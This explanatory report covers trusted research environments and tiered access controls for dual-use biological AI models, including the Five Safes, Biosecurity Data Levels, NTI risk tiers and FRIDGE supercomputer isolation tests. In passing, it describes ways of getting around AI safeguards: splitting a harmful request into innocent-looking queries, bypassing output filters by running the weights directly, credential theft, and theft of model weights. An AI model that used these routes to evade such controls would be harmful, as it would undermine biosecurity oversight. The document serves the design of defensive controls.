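# Trusted research environments for dual-use AI models in universities

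## What a trusted research environment is, and what changes when it holds a dual-use model

A trusted research environment (TRE) is a controlled computing space where approved researchers analyse sensitive material and only checked outputs may leave. Statistical offices, health services and universities run TREs, sometimes called "data enclaves" or "safe havens", and some are about two decades old. *Machine learning models, trusted research environments and UK health data* (Kerasidou, Malone and colleagues, 2023) contrasts TREs with the older practice of data release, where an approved researcher downloads a copy of the data and the owner risks losing control of it. In a TRE, the data stay on a server inside the environment and researchers analyse them there. The outputs that leave are normally tables, graphs or statistical models.

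Most existing TREs were built to keep private facts about patients, pupils and taxpayers from becoming public. Biosecurity researchers work on preventing the deliberate creation or release of harmful organisms. Since about 2025, they have proposed also using TREs to hold AI models that could help someone cause mass harm, along with the data used to train those models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) makes that case for data on dangerous viruses and for models trained on such data. How well a design made for privacy suits this use depends on what a TRE does day to day.

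### One researcher, from application to release

SecureLab, which the UK Data Service runs from the University of Essex, has held confidential survey data since 2011. Suppose a researcher needs detailed records from the Millennium Cohort Study, a long-running British survey, to study whether illness in early childhood lowers exam results. The UK Data Service's *Apply to access non-ONS controlled data* requires her to have a degree with a good share of mathematics or statistics, or three years of quantitative experience, and her project must serve the public good. Staff screen her proposal, and the data owner decides whether to approve it. She signs a contract with the University of Essex, which an officer who can accept legal responsibility for her whole university must countersign. She takes a course on the law, the penalties and the methods for making statistics safe, while technicians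 check her office computer. *UKDS SecureLab* (2023), an earlier application guide from the UK Data Service, gives an expected time of about three months for a well-prepared application that needs no changes.

According to the UK Data Service's *UKDS SecureLab user guide* (2025), the researcher receives her password only after passing the course test. She logs in with that password and a six-digit code that changes every 30 seconds. She sees an ordinary Windows desktop with statistics software, no internet connection, and a notice that SecureLab records the session. She can read the original data but not overwrite them. Staff inspect any code of her own before she can bring it in. She may not copy files between her projects or write down a number from the screen.

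Getting a result out takes the most work. She has to write up her findings inside SecureLab in nearly publishable form and submit the file for output checking, a review that every file must pass before it leaves. Two people check it independently. No cell in a table may describe fewer than ten people, households or firms, and no single one may account for more than 43.75% of a total. A linear regression needs at least ten degrees of freedom, meaning at least ten more observations than estimated quantities. The checkers also compare the paper with the proposal that the data owner approved, and send it back to the owner if it differs too much. She can usually expect a first answer within five working days.

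### The Five Safes

Behind most TREs stands a framework called the Five Safes, which the UK Office for National Statistics introduced in 2003. It breaks a decision about access into five questions, which the website *The Five Safes* sets out in general terms. For the study of childhood illness they come to something like this:

- **Safe projects:** does a study of illness and exam results serve the public?
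- **Safe people:** will this researcher handle the records properly?
- **Safe settings:** does the environment stop her from copying them, on purpose or by mistake?
- **Safe data:** could she recognise a child from the records, even without names?
- **Safe outputs:** could a reader of the published table work out who is in it?

The answers are considered together. SecureLab can hold very detailed records because it tightly controls the people and the setting, whereas a file on the open web has to be harmless without those controls. Kerasidou and colleagues stress that the framework guides a discussion and does not prescribe its result, so two TREs can both follow the Five Safes and differ considerably in strictness.

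### What there is to share in a model

A dual-use AI model is one whose useful scientific abilities could also help someone cause serious harm. Many are biological models, which learn from data such as protein or genome sequences to predict or design biological things. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, gives the example of tools that predict how deadly an emerging virus is or how readily it spreads. Vaccine developers need that knowledge, but someone trying to make the virus more dangerous could also use it. In chemistry, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how researchers repurposed a drug-discovery model within hours, and it listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules. Many biological models add little to such risks,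 and nobody proposes restricting access to them.

Carter and Butchello explain what a user can do with each of the three things a developer can share: code, training data and model weights. The code contains the model's design and is often enough for a reviewer to judge the developer's contribution, but the model doesn't work until someone trains it. A competent user who has both the code and the training data can build an equivalent model, if they can pay for the computing. The weights are the numbers learned during training. Anyone who has the weights and the code can use all of the model's capabilities, retrain it for a new purpose, remove its safeguards and pass it on.

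There are also three ways to let someone use a finished model, and they leave the provider with very different powers.

| Way of sharing | What the user gets | What the provider can still see | What the provider can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | The weights themselves | Almost nothing after the download | Almost nothing; only the licence terms remain |
| Hosted access | Answers from a model on the provider's machines | Each request, and the number and pattern of requests | A single request or a whole account |
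| Use inside a TRE | A workspace beside the model, and checked results | Logins, activity in the workspace, every file the user wants to take out | Imports, export of the weights, a single output or a whole account |

Licence terms only weakly constrain how people use a released model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Meta's openly released models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it, and notes that nobody can recall weights once they are public. A TRE therefore cannot contain the many biological tools that are already public. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of 57 leading tools in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

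Hosted access and a TRE differ mostly in how closely the user can work with the model. A hosted service typically returns answers to queries, which suits a biologist who wants a prediction. A researcher who wants to retrain the model, or study why it fails, needs to run her own code next to it, which a TRE can allow without releasing the weights. The two categories overlap, however. As Carter and Butchello note, some hosted services let users retrain a model on their own data without seeing its weights.

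### From protecting people to containing a capability

A privacy TRE protects facts about people, and an output does harm if it identifies someone. The checker in Essex can use a rule to look for this, because a table cell with only three people in it is risky whatever the study is about and whoever reads it. A TRE designed to prevent misuse protects a capability. Its harmful outputs may be ordinary scientific results, such as a ranked list of mutations or a protein design, that look no different from harmless ones. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes the same problem with requests to AI systems, where a query may be harmless or harmful depending on who sends it and why.

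Only some of the Five Safes carry over cleanly to biosecurity, although Bloomfield and colleagues write that TRE practices "map cleanly" onto it.

The safe settings principle carries over best, because a sealed machine with no route to the internet contains a set of weights much as it contains a health record. Large-scale AI training is harder to accommodate. Bloomfield and colleagues expect that it may need special computing clusters or a deal with a large cloud company. The TREs they hold up as examples, such as OpenSAFELY in England and a national COVID-19 data enclave in the United States, do not host it.

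The safe projects check keeps the same form, since a committee can read a proposal about a virus model as it reads one about exam results. But the committee has a harder question to answer, because an applicant who can argue for a project's public benefit may not be able to see its possible misuse. *Urgent action needed to secure UK AI research* (2025), Cardiff University's summary of a report its academics wrote with the Alan Turing Institute, lists assessing future misuse among the things academics find difficult.

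"Safe people" carries over in part. Identity checks, contracts and training all transfer, but they were designed for honest researchers who might make mistakes. The UK Data Service tells users on the first page of its guide that SecureLab "is based on trust". A biosecurity TRE also has to consider applicants who have the right degree and employer but intend harm. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on when AI models should refuse biological requests, lists the gaps in vetting: users share credentials, impostors spoof them, and identity checks don't establish intent.

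The principle of safe data hardly carries over. Removing names from the childhood records does not harm the study of exam results. Pathogen data contain no names, and the measurements that make them hazardous are often the ones that make them useful. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore replace de-identification with a ranking by hazard, their Biosecurity Data Levels, and suggest that a TRE store derived summaries instead of raw sequences where the research allows it. That reduces what a user can reach but does not make the remaining data safe in the sense used in TREs for health records.

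Safe outputs is the weakest fit. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that checkers also screen for dangerous sequences, laboratory protocols and advice on optimisation, and that a TRE could release only aggregates, statistics or vetted summaries. They report no trial of such a check. For a team designing a vaccine component, the sequence is the result, so a rule allowing only aggregates to leave would end the project. Automatic screening can also miss hazards. Chan and colleagues explain that the screening of DNA orders has relied largely on similarity to known hazards, and that AI can produce designs that keep a harmful function while looking different.

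The UK Data Service's SecureLab guide warns, in discussing privacy, that output checkers cannot be expected to be experts in every field and cannot check across different outputs. The first limitation matters less for privacy checks, because counting the people in a table cell takes no knowledge of the subject, but a checker needs that knowledge to judge whether an output could be misused. The second limitation means that someone could, over time, take out in ten harmless-looking files what no checker would pass in one.

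*Using the Five Safes*, on the same website as the five questions, classes projects, people and settings as managerial controls, and data and outputs as statistical ones. The controls that work less well for a dual-use model are almost exactly the statistical ones. If they do little against misuse, a university must rely almost entirely on the managerial controls, and if it copies its health-data TRE for a virus model without strengthening those, the new system will be weaker than the original.

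### Who or what the environment has to stop

A TRE is worst at handling an approved user with bad intent. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, from the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), defines an insider as someone who exploits legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. Such a person has already passed every access check. Chan and colleagues treat insiders as a distinct risk because they can get around verification and monitoring, and so weaken the safeguards in the model too. Recording may deter insiders and helps an investigation afterwards, but it cannot remove what they have learned. SecureLab forbids its users to write down what they see, but they can still remember it.

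An outsider with a stolen account looks like an approved user. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* describes how attackers in 2023 used credential stuffing, trying passwords leaked from other sites, to get genetic and ancestry data on millions of customers of the testing company 23andMe. The changing login code and the approved office computer make this much harder at SecureLab. Bloomfield and colleagues would add automatic alerts, for instance when an account logs in from an unexpected country. Old accounts need attention too. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, RUSI found that outside evaluators of AI models may keep their access after they no longer need it, because there are no standard procedures for revoking it.

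A state or criminal group may try to steal the weights, and one successful copy puts the model beyond every control described so far. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, warned in 2025 that hostile states may steal university AI research for malicious use. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK AI Research Under Threat From Nation-State Hackers* lists China, Russia, North Korea and Iran as the states the institute considers most threatening. The institute's researchers found uneven awareness of the danger and weak incentives to follow official security guidance. ITPro's *UK AI research is under threat from hostile nations* adds a Microsoft warning that almost half of UK higher education institutions were seeing breaches or cyberattacks every week. These figures and warnings concern universities and AI research in general, so they are weak evidence of how often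 anyone targets a dangerous biological model. Public evidence on that is thin, partly because, as RUSI notes, government and university sensitivities limit reporting of incidents and near-misses. A TRE makes theft harder by keeping the weights off laptops and shared drives, but it also gathers them in one place that is worth attacking. Its administrators can also reach the weights unless something like a hardware enclave, a protected part of the processor, shuts them out.

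A researcher who accidentally uploads the wrong folder alongside a paper can make a model's weights as public as a thief could. Academic publishing increases this risk because, as the Turing researchers observed, journals often reject papers whose data and code are not available. The bluntest protection is to ban all model exports. UK LLC, a TRE for long-running British population studies, already does this. Under its December 2025 policy, researchers may ask to bring AI models in but cannot currently export them. The rule is meant to protect privacy, since a model trained on participants' records may disclose something about them, but it would also keep a dangerous model inside, along with every harmless model that researchers train there.

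## Proposals for tiered access to dangerous data and models

UK LLC bans the export of all AI models. Two proposals from early 2026 aim to single out the dangerous material, so that strict controls apply to only a small part of biology. Bloomfield and colleagues propose doing this for the data used to train models, and Carter and Butchello for the finished models.

### Five levels of pathogen data

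Bloomfield and colleagues rank data by what an AI model would probably learn from them. Their Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) run from 0 to 4, and each level generally adds controls to those of the level below. The name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are separate, so an experiment in a level 3 laboratory doesn't necessarily produce BDL-3 data.

| Level | Data, in broad terms | Condition of access | Examples of added controls |
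|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | None | Monitoring, if the provider wants it |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access | Audit logs, download limits, a record of the user's stated purpose |
| BDL-2 | Measurements of how viruses that could cause animal pandemics behave, such as which species they infect | Accredited identity | Hardware login keys, hidden marks that identify a leaked copy |
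| BDL-3 | Measurements of how human viruses spread, cause disease or resist immunity and medicines | Approval of the particular use | A TRE, hardware enclaves, decoy records that raise an alarm |
| BDL-4 | Measurements of variants of potential pandemic viruses that are worse than the known natural ones | Screening in advance | A TRE, records of where the data came from, facial recognition |

The ranking depends mostly on whether the data include laboratory measurements of what a virus does, which biologists call functional data. A viral genome by itself is BDL-1 data, and attaching functional data moves it to a higher level. Functional data take money and expertise to produce. In *Bioinfohazards*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the framework, said this makes them a potentially useful "choke point". Nobody keeps count,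 but her informed guess was that about 99% of biological data would stay at BDL-0 and that the top two levels would affect dozens of laboratories or fewer.

Approved researchers can take the data away at levels up to BDL-2, where the controls mostly help the provider keep track of who has a copy and trace any leak. From BDL-3 upwards, the data stay inside a TRE because tracing a leak does not undo it. Bloomfield and colleagues also note that TREs are expensive to run, especially with enough computing for AI, which is a good reason not to require one for every viral genome.

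### What the TRE would have to do

The paper sets four requirements for a TRE that holds such data, following the Five Safes but with people and projects merged. The TRE classifies its data by hazard and stores only what each project needs. Its machines are isolated, accept no connections from the internet and let users install only approved software. They also give secure access to the graphics processors needed for model training. Researchers and their institutions sign agreements that restrict the data to work in the public interest and forbid malicious or "unduly dangerous" aims. Output checkers screen files for biosecurity risks as well as privacy risks.

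The strictest rule is that the TRE must bar the export of raw weights from any model trained on "high-hazard content". Pannu explained in her interview with The Cognitive Revolution that restricting BDL-3 or BDL-4 data achieves nothing if someone trains a model on it and then publishes the model.

However, Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest that a TRE issue model cards listing barred uses and the safety tests a developer must run before "model extraction". They evidently expect some models to leave the TRE, but they don't say which ones. A doctoral student might retrain a public model on a small BDL-3 dataset and hope to publish it with her thesis. Before starting, she would need to know whether "high-hazard" means everything from BDL-3 up, because her plan depends on it.

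Some of the listed controls are not ready to be required. A university that wanted to meet the BDL-3 requirements today could buy some of the controls but would have to wait for the rest. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that few academics have access to hardware enclaves, and that using them to keep data hidden throughout a research project "may be very difficult or impossible". Editing the sequences may also remove hidden marks.

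### A board, deadlines and appeals

Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to turn these broad descriptions into rules. Experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics would specify which virus families, measurements and quantities of data belong at each level, and revise the list regularly. The board's rules would bind companies as well as universities.

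The proposed controls would cover only newly created data. Jaime Yassif, an adviser to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), defends a similar limit in a commentary on the NTI website, arguing that most of the data future biological models need does not exist yet. Yassif also argues that trying to remove data that is already public would probably fail and could harm health systems that rely on it.

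Under the proposal, the head of a laboratory classifies her planned data before collecting any, ideally with a simple tool from the Board. An institutional or regional committee reviews her decision within a guaranteed time. The Board reviews the most worrying kinds of experiment. A researcher who disagrees with a ruling can appeal to an independent body.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose deadlines and appeals in response to complaints about the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. NIH committees can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and researchers have little chance to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues promise faster decisions but don't specify a number of days or say what happens when a committee misses its deadline. If the request is then approved automatically, an overworked committee will let dangerous data through, but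 if it is refused, the deadline does little to help the researcher.

Congress would pay for a shared TRE platform to help small laboratories comply, and usage fees could support its running costs. Pannu described a different arrangement to The Cognitive Revolution, in which universities and large collaborations build their own TREs to government standards, partly because researchers have disliked some government-run ones. If only a few dozen laboratories hold such data, a shared platform seems better for most of them. Checking outputs for misuse requires people who understand virology, and separate TREs would compete for the same few experts. A shared platform would, however, concentrate more dangerous data in one place.

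Bloomfield, Pannu and others made the case to a wider audience in "Biological data governance in an age of AI", a policy article in *Science* in February 2026. According to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by an academic at the University of Virginia, the article cites OpenSAFELY and All of Us, an NIH health research programme, as evidence that tiered access is feasible. Both restrict access to data to protect privacy, and neither had to stop anyone from building a dangerous model.

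Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework, which overstates the support for its details. Yassif, who signed the researchers' statement, describes it as a call for a wide range of technical and policy measures, issued after a conference in 2025. The statement is good evidence that many scientists want some controls on data, but little evidence of whether they would choose these five levels.

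### Four risk levels for finished models

Controls on new data do not affect models that developers have already trained. Carter and Butchello propose four risk levels for biological AI models, with access conditions that depend on both the risk level and how the model is shared. A model ranks higher if it has abilities that someone could misuse, and higher still if it was trained on new laboratory data, produces designs unlike anything in nature or works across many organisms.

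| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may have hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Learned from sequences across many forms of life, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one gene-therapy virus | The same, with a reason to use the model | Identifiable, legitimate users |
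| 4, high | Learned from genomes of high-risk pathogens, validated with new laboratory data | The same, with a specific project that needs the model | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the model |

Above level 1, hosted access to a model is subject to the conditions one level down, because the provider keeps the weights and can monitor how people use the model.

The level 3 example is a model that designs variants of adeno-associated virus that can escape patients' immunity. Doctors use this virus, which is not known to cause disease, to carry working genes into patients' cells, but some patients are already immune to it, which can block the treatment. The ability to escape immunity would make a dangerous virus worse, but this model probably wouldn't work on other viruses.

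Suppose a postdoctoral researcher wants hosted access to a biological design tool. An automatic check confirms her email address or phone number. The provider then confirms that she belongs to an institution with a legitimate interest in such tools. A university email address may be enough to show this. Once approved, she can request designs, and the provider can screen her requests for signs of a more dangerous virus.

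To download the full model, a researcher has to pass several checks beyond those already described. The provider calls her by phone or video, or inspects her government-issued identification. It confirms that she works in science by looking for publications, conference talks or an ORCID (a researcher's identification number). If a course on preventing misuse of such models exists, she completes it. She also accepts a licence that forbids her to pass the model on, possibly by signing it rather than clicking to accept. The provider asks for a project plan only for a full download at level 4, where it also looks at grant documents or contacts a colleague who knows about the work.

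The looser conditions for hosted access make sense only if someone monitors the requests. Carter and Butchello concede that many monitoring methods are "underdeveloped". A provider that adopted the table's hosted column without monitoring would have weaker checks. Neither route would do much to stop an insider. Companies that make DNA to order are stricter with their riskiest orders, and often want signed approval from a biosafety officer. They have more reason to be strict because they ship physical material, but a level 4 model seems dangerous enough to warrant the same approval.

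The two frameworks differ on how to handle the weights of the most dangerous models. Bloomfield and colleagues would keep the weights of the level 4 example in a TRE, along with the kind of data it was trained on. Carter and Butchello would let an approved user with a suitable project download them. They also mention the option, for levels 3 and 4, of placing the weights on protected infrastructure that prevents downloading, which is close to a TRE. This should be mandatory for level 4, because a licence cannot stop anyone from copying a file.

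University incentives are also a problem. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, whose author sits on promotion committees, points out that these committees reward openly released code and weights, and that most would not count a managed release as a comparable achievement. A young researcher who follows the NTI framework may therefore do extra work for less credit.

### Matching answers to credentials

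Both frameworks control access to a whole dataset or model. For AI systems that answer questions on many subjects, Wybitul proposes a finer control, which checks each answer against the user's verified credentials. In his example from biology, anyone can get basic knowledge, a gene-editing protocol requires a verified identity, and an answer about the surface proteins of viruses requires a biosafety certificate. The system would refuse sensitive questions by default but tell the user which credential would unlock the answer. In unclear cases, it might answer and keep a more detailed log.

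The certificate requirement is partly meant to stop people from splitting a harmful request into a series of innocent-looking questions. Users without a certificate would be blocked from asking any question in the series that falls in the restricted category. The identity checks could cost less than $2 per user with existing commercial services.

From Anthropic's data on how people use its AI models, Wybitul estimates that even if every question about pathogens required verification, only 0.85% of queries would be affected. That figure is an average over all users, but a virologist would face the check in much of her daily work. The burden on her would depend on how easily she could get the certificate, and Wybitul accepts that some countries may not offer one.

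Nobody has shown that sorting answers would work. Wybitul describes three ways to do it: separate models for different users, a single model with its sensitive knowledge in detachable parts, and an outside filter that checks each answer. He calls the detachable parts "entirely theoretical". Outside filters already exist, but developers have not validated them for this kind of sorting.

The proposal also suits general AI assistants better than specialised biological models. According to Chan and colleagues, biological models have no representation of a user's intent and cannot refuse a request, so safety depends mostly on external controls. Under hosted access, an outside filter could still inspect a biological model's designs, but it would have to recognise a dangerous one, an unsolved problem that output checkers in a TRE also face. If a TRE lets a researcher run the weights with her own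 code, she may be able to bypass the filter.

### CEPI's combination of layers

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, plans to combine several of these controls in one system. In *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, Carter and Olsen describe an AI platform meant to speed up work on a new disease, from detecting the pathogen to applying for a vaccine licence. Its AI agents would plan and carry out multi-step tasks using data and tools from partners around the world.

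CEPI plans to base access on the risk of each dataset or tool, with stricter checks for more dangerous ones. It also plans to add cybersecurity, leave data with their holders, and put guardrails on individual models. An AI agent would monitor the whole system and flag possible risks. The same access tiers would protect clinical records, human genomes and companies' proprietary data. This could save effort, because users who need the most sensitive material will already have signed legal agreements with CEPI for other reasons.

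CEPI has to serve scientists in countries whose universities may be unfamiliar to the people who check credentials. It discussed this problem with the World Health Organization's Regional Office for Africa at a workshop in Nairobi on 3 and 4 March 2026. Participants wanted a representative and trusted body to govern decisions about trusted users, and wanted those decisions to take account of local context. Carter and Olsen also want clear, objective criteria fixed in advance. This conflicts with taking account of local context, because a fixed criterion such as a publication record is easy to apply consistently but may exclude a competent public health laboratory that rarely publishes.

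CEPI's plan resembles the NTI framework, but the resemblance is weak evidence that experts reached the same answer independently, because Sarah Carter is an author of both documents and the philanthropy Sentinel Bio supports both projects.

### What exists so far

Carter and Olsen write that technical development of CEPI's system is "just beginning" and that no ready-made solutions or established best practices exist for biosecurity in biological AI tools.

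NTI's own demonstration platform does not seem to have opened. In January 2026, NTI announced that it would "explore the possibility" of building one with technical partners. A month later, Yassif wrote more firmly that NTI would next define its risk tiers and work with partners to develop the platform. An NTI article about its work, dated 17 September 2026, still describes managed access as a "proposed framework". The same article describes a working prototype for another safeguard, a signed record of how a genetic sequence was designed.

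A university TRE built specifically to limit misuse is equally hard to find. Bloomfield and colleagues' examples all come from health research. Some virology laboratories may well have something similar without publicising it. Pannu told The Cognitive Revolution that those producing BDL-4 data probably limit access already, but not through any formal system.

The British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes the lab as an independent non-profit organisation that will get trusted access to the companies' models and develop defences against disease. It will work with universities, but the announcement does not describe a TRE that their researchers could enter.

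The nearest US equivalent to the publicly funded platform is a bill, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026), which would establish a large biological data resource at a Department of Energy national laboratory. The bill's sponsors mainly want to strengthen American competitiveness, but Clarksville Now's *Van Epps, Auchincloss and Young launch effort to create biological data resource* reports that the bill would also require access controls matched to the data's sensitivity. Such a platform could hold BDL-3 data if Congress wanted it to.

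Bloomfield and colleagues hoped that the NIH would write the first rules if Congress was slow. In December 2025, the NIH (2025) proposed a policy on controlled-access data, but it concerns human research participants and so again addresses privacy. The US government has gone further in restricting experiments. FASEB's *Washington Update* describes a new independent board that will review high-risk research for all federal agencies. The policy behind it replaces the earlier rules on dual-use research, according to UCSF's *NIH Announces U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. The new board makes a Pathogen Data Board look less far-fetched. But the new policy restricts federal funding for experiments, whereas the Pathogen Data Board would govern data and bind privately funded scientists too.

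### Do dangerous abilities depend on particular data?

Because so little has been built, the case for tiered access rests mostly on arguments about design. These can show whether a set of controls is consistent and where it has gaps, such as the NTI framework allowing level 4 weights to be handed over, but not how often committees would misclassify data, how many dangerous files output checkers would miss, or how many attackers would give up instead of finding another route.

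Bloomfield and colleagues state that the BDL framework also depends on two factual assumptions. The first is that an AI model gains an ability mainly from data closely related to that ability, so a model needs sequences from human viruses to design or predict them well. The second is that functional data matter most for the most dangerous abilities, because a genome alone reveals too little about how a virus behaves in a living body. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) gives some general support by predicting that biological AI tools will continue to need large datasets.

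The framework "would require revision", according to the paper, if large models can work out from plentiful sequences what functional data would show. Several existing models predict how well a virus will thrive from sequences alone. Pannu asked on The Cognitive Revolution whether a model can fill in the gap when a small part of the data is missing.

The limited evidence supports the first assumption better than the second. Two large biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, did worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left viral sequences out of the training data. But those sequences are BDL-1 data, which the framework would still let approved researchers download. Several researchers who helped write the framework later retrained Evo 2 on sequences from human viruses, and it also became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. BDL-3 is meant to guard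 against that kind of ability, but the model improved at it with BDL-1 data. These results support controlling viral data of some kind, but they give much less support for placing the strictest controls on functional data. A university could run an excellent TRE for new measurements while someone else trained a model with a similar ability on genomes that are already public.

Lowering the threshold so that raw viral sequences also went into TREs would be a greater burden, because the rules would affect far more than a few dozen laboratories. Yassif says it is an open question how broad data controls need to be, including whether they should extend beyond human pathogens. Some data is also outside the control of any university or American board. *The time window before biological AI spreads* points out that companies and states hold datasets that outsiders cannot inspect, which makes it hard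 to know what a model trained on them could do.

### Borderline cases and outbreaks

Even if the assumption is right, people will disagree about where particular data belong. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing dual-use policies for asking scientists what an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce, a phrase they consider too vague for consistent decisions, but their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 use the same words. They intend the Board to replace them with objective rules, but the vagueness may be hard to remove, because a laboratory is much less likely to know what an AI model could learn from its measurements than which virus it has in the freezer. In the podcast episode *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) discuss classification by capability instead of by pathogen as one of the framework's main challenges.

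Measurements of how variants of adeno-associated virus, the gene-therapy virus, escape immunity fit the general description of BDL-3, which covers immune evasion in viruses from families likely to infect humans. It is less clear whether they fit the more detailed list under BDL-3, which refers to families that are "demonstrably or likely pathogenic to humans". Adeno-associated virus is not known to cause disease, but parvovirus B19, which belongs to the same family, does. One committee could reasonably require a TRE for these data while another let the laboratory post them online.

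The head of the laboratory makes the first decision, and she has an interest in choosing the lower level, since she would otherwise have to move her work into a TRE and might be unable to publish her model. This is why committee review matters, and why a ruling on one gene-therapy dataset should bind later committees. The NTI framework is weaker here because a developer may in practice rank her own model without review. Carter and Butchello recommend an assessment with biosecurity experts, but recognise that many developers have no access to any.

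Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for pathogens that are causing a significant outbreak, so that scientists can share data immediately. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by the same University of Virginia academic, tests this exception against the events of early 2020. Researchers openly shared the first genome of the new virus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories were measuring how its proteins attach to human cells, which might well have counted as BDL-3 or BDL-4 data. Vaccine developers were choosing their candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The restrictions would have had to be lifted before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was, and perhaps before the expert panel responsible for lifting them had met.

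The author concludes that the exception has to work quickly, without lengthy deliberation. An automatic trigger would achieve that, but nobody could withdraw the data it released after a false alarm. Emergency admission to a TRE would avoid this problem if the TRE could approve hundreds of new users within days. SecureLab takes three months to process a well-prepared application, so an application submitted when the first genome was published would have been processed well after the pandemic was declared.

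## Demonstrations of secure computing for AI research

The TREs that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for dangerous pathogen data would need enough graphics processors to train an AI model, and few TREs have them. Most of these processors are in supercomputers, which many projects share and which usually lack a TRE's controls over who sees the data and what leaves the system. In the talk *FRIDGE*, O'Reilly (2026), the Alan Turing Institute's director of research engineering, adds that it is hard to establish trust between two systems even when both are TREs.

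Engineers have demonstrated that a trusted research environment (TRE) can take over part of a supercomputer or use processors that hide their contents from the machine's owner. The published tests used general language models, so they provide little direct evidence about biological models.

### How FRIDGE borrows part of a supercomputer

FRIDGE (Federated Research Infrastructure by Data Governance Extension) connects existing TREs to the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the British government's supercomputers for AI. AIRR currently consists of Dawn at the University of Cambridge and Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia processors. The Alan Turing Institute developed FRIDGE with those two universities and University College London.

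Suppose a researcher at King's College London wants to train a model on 170,000 brain scans, one of the datasets the project plans to use. Staff in Bristol disconnect a group of computers from the internet and the rest of Isambard-AI, then hand control of them to King's. Staff at King's set up these computers as part of their own TRE, then open an encrypted connection that lets the two parts of the TRE communicate only with each other.

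The group of computers is now an isolated tenancy, a section of a shared computer that software and network rules seal off for one TRE. *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (Watson, Kawafi and colleagues, 2026) describes what the tenancy contains. An access network receives traffic from King's and stores the approved software images, which are packages containing a program and everything it needs to run. The basic images come from public collections, and King's adds its own. The processors that do the computing are on a separate, isolated network with no direct connection to the outside.

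If the researcher is allowed to submit jobs, she sends a request to train her model from her usual desktop in the King's TRE. A relay in the access network passes it to the isolated network, where the job runs. The scans reach the processors through the same connection, under the control of staff at King's, and the system keeps them in encrypted storage. Results return to the King's TRE, where they must pass output checking before she can take them away.

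King's therefore decides who uses the data, what software runs and which results leave, while Bristol supplies the machines and secures the tenancy. According to The Alan Turing Institute's *FRIDGE*, the borrowed section formally counts as part of the existing TRE, so King's doesn't need a data-sharing agreement with Bristol or new agreements with the data's owners. The same arrangement would suit a university that has good vetting for a virus model but too few processors.

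*FRIDGE GOV*, the project's governance documentation, applies the Five Safes to this arrangement. A TRE can connect only after completing a trial deployment, an audit and a penetration test, in which specialists try to break in. Each project needs approval from the data provider and from the body that allocates supercomputer time. A project involving a dangerous model would also need a biosecurity reviewer, because neither would normally have one.

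The designers also followed the Standard Architecture for Trusted Research Environments (SATRE), a specification from DARE UK, a British programme for research on sensitive data. SATRE lists requirements and recommendations against which anyone can assess a TRE. Watson and colleagues say FRIDGE complies with it, though a follow-on project still has to assess how well the governance matches.

A university without a TRE could start with K8TRE, an open-source TRE that runs on many kinds of computer. *K8TRE and FRIDGE* (Harding, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that several institutions are putting K8TRE into regular use. K8TRE can use FRIDGE to reach a supercomputer because FRIDGE secures the tenancy without prescribing what runs inside it.

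### Tests on Isambard-AI

The fast network between Isambard-AI's processors bypasses the operating system, including the rules that normally separate one user's traffic from another's. Watson and colleagues therefore gave each job a numerical label, and the network delivers messages only between programs with the same label.

Watson and colleagues first confirmed that two programs with the same label could communicate, both on one machine and across two. When they changed the label on one side, communication stopped. They then gave a third program the label and service number of one of the others and had it try to eavesdrop. The attempt failed because the network also checks an identity that a program cannot change from inside its package. They call this a preliminary penetration test, and it covers only one kind of attack.

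The team also ran Llama 3.1 405B, a freely downloadable language model with 405 billion parameters, on eight processors in two machines. With isolation on, the model produced text about three times as fast as it did under the Bristol centre's published instructions. Watson and colleagues think they improved the set-up by accident, so the isolation probably did not cause the speedup. Still, the test shows that a large model can run at a useful speed in an isolated tenancy.

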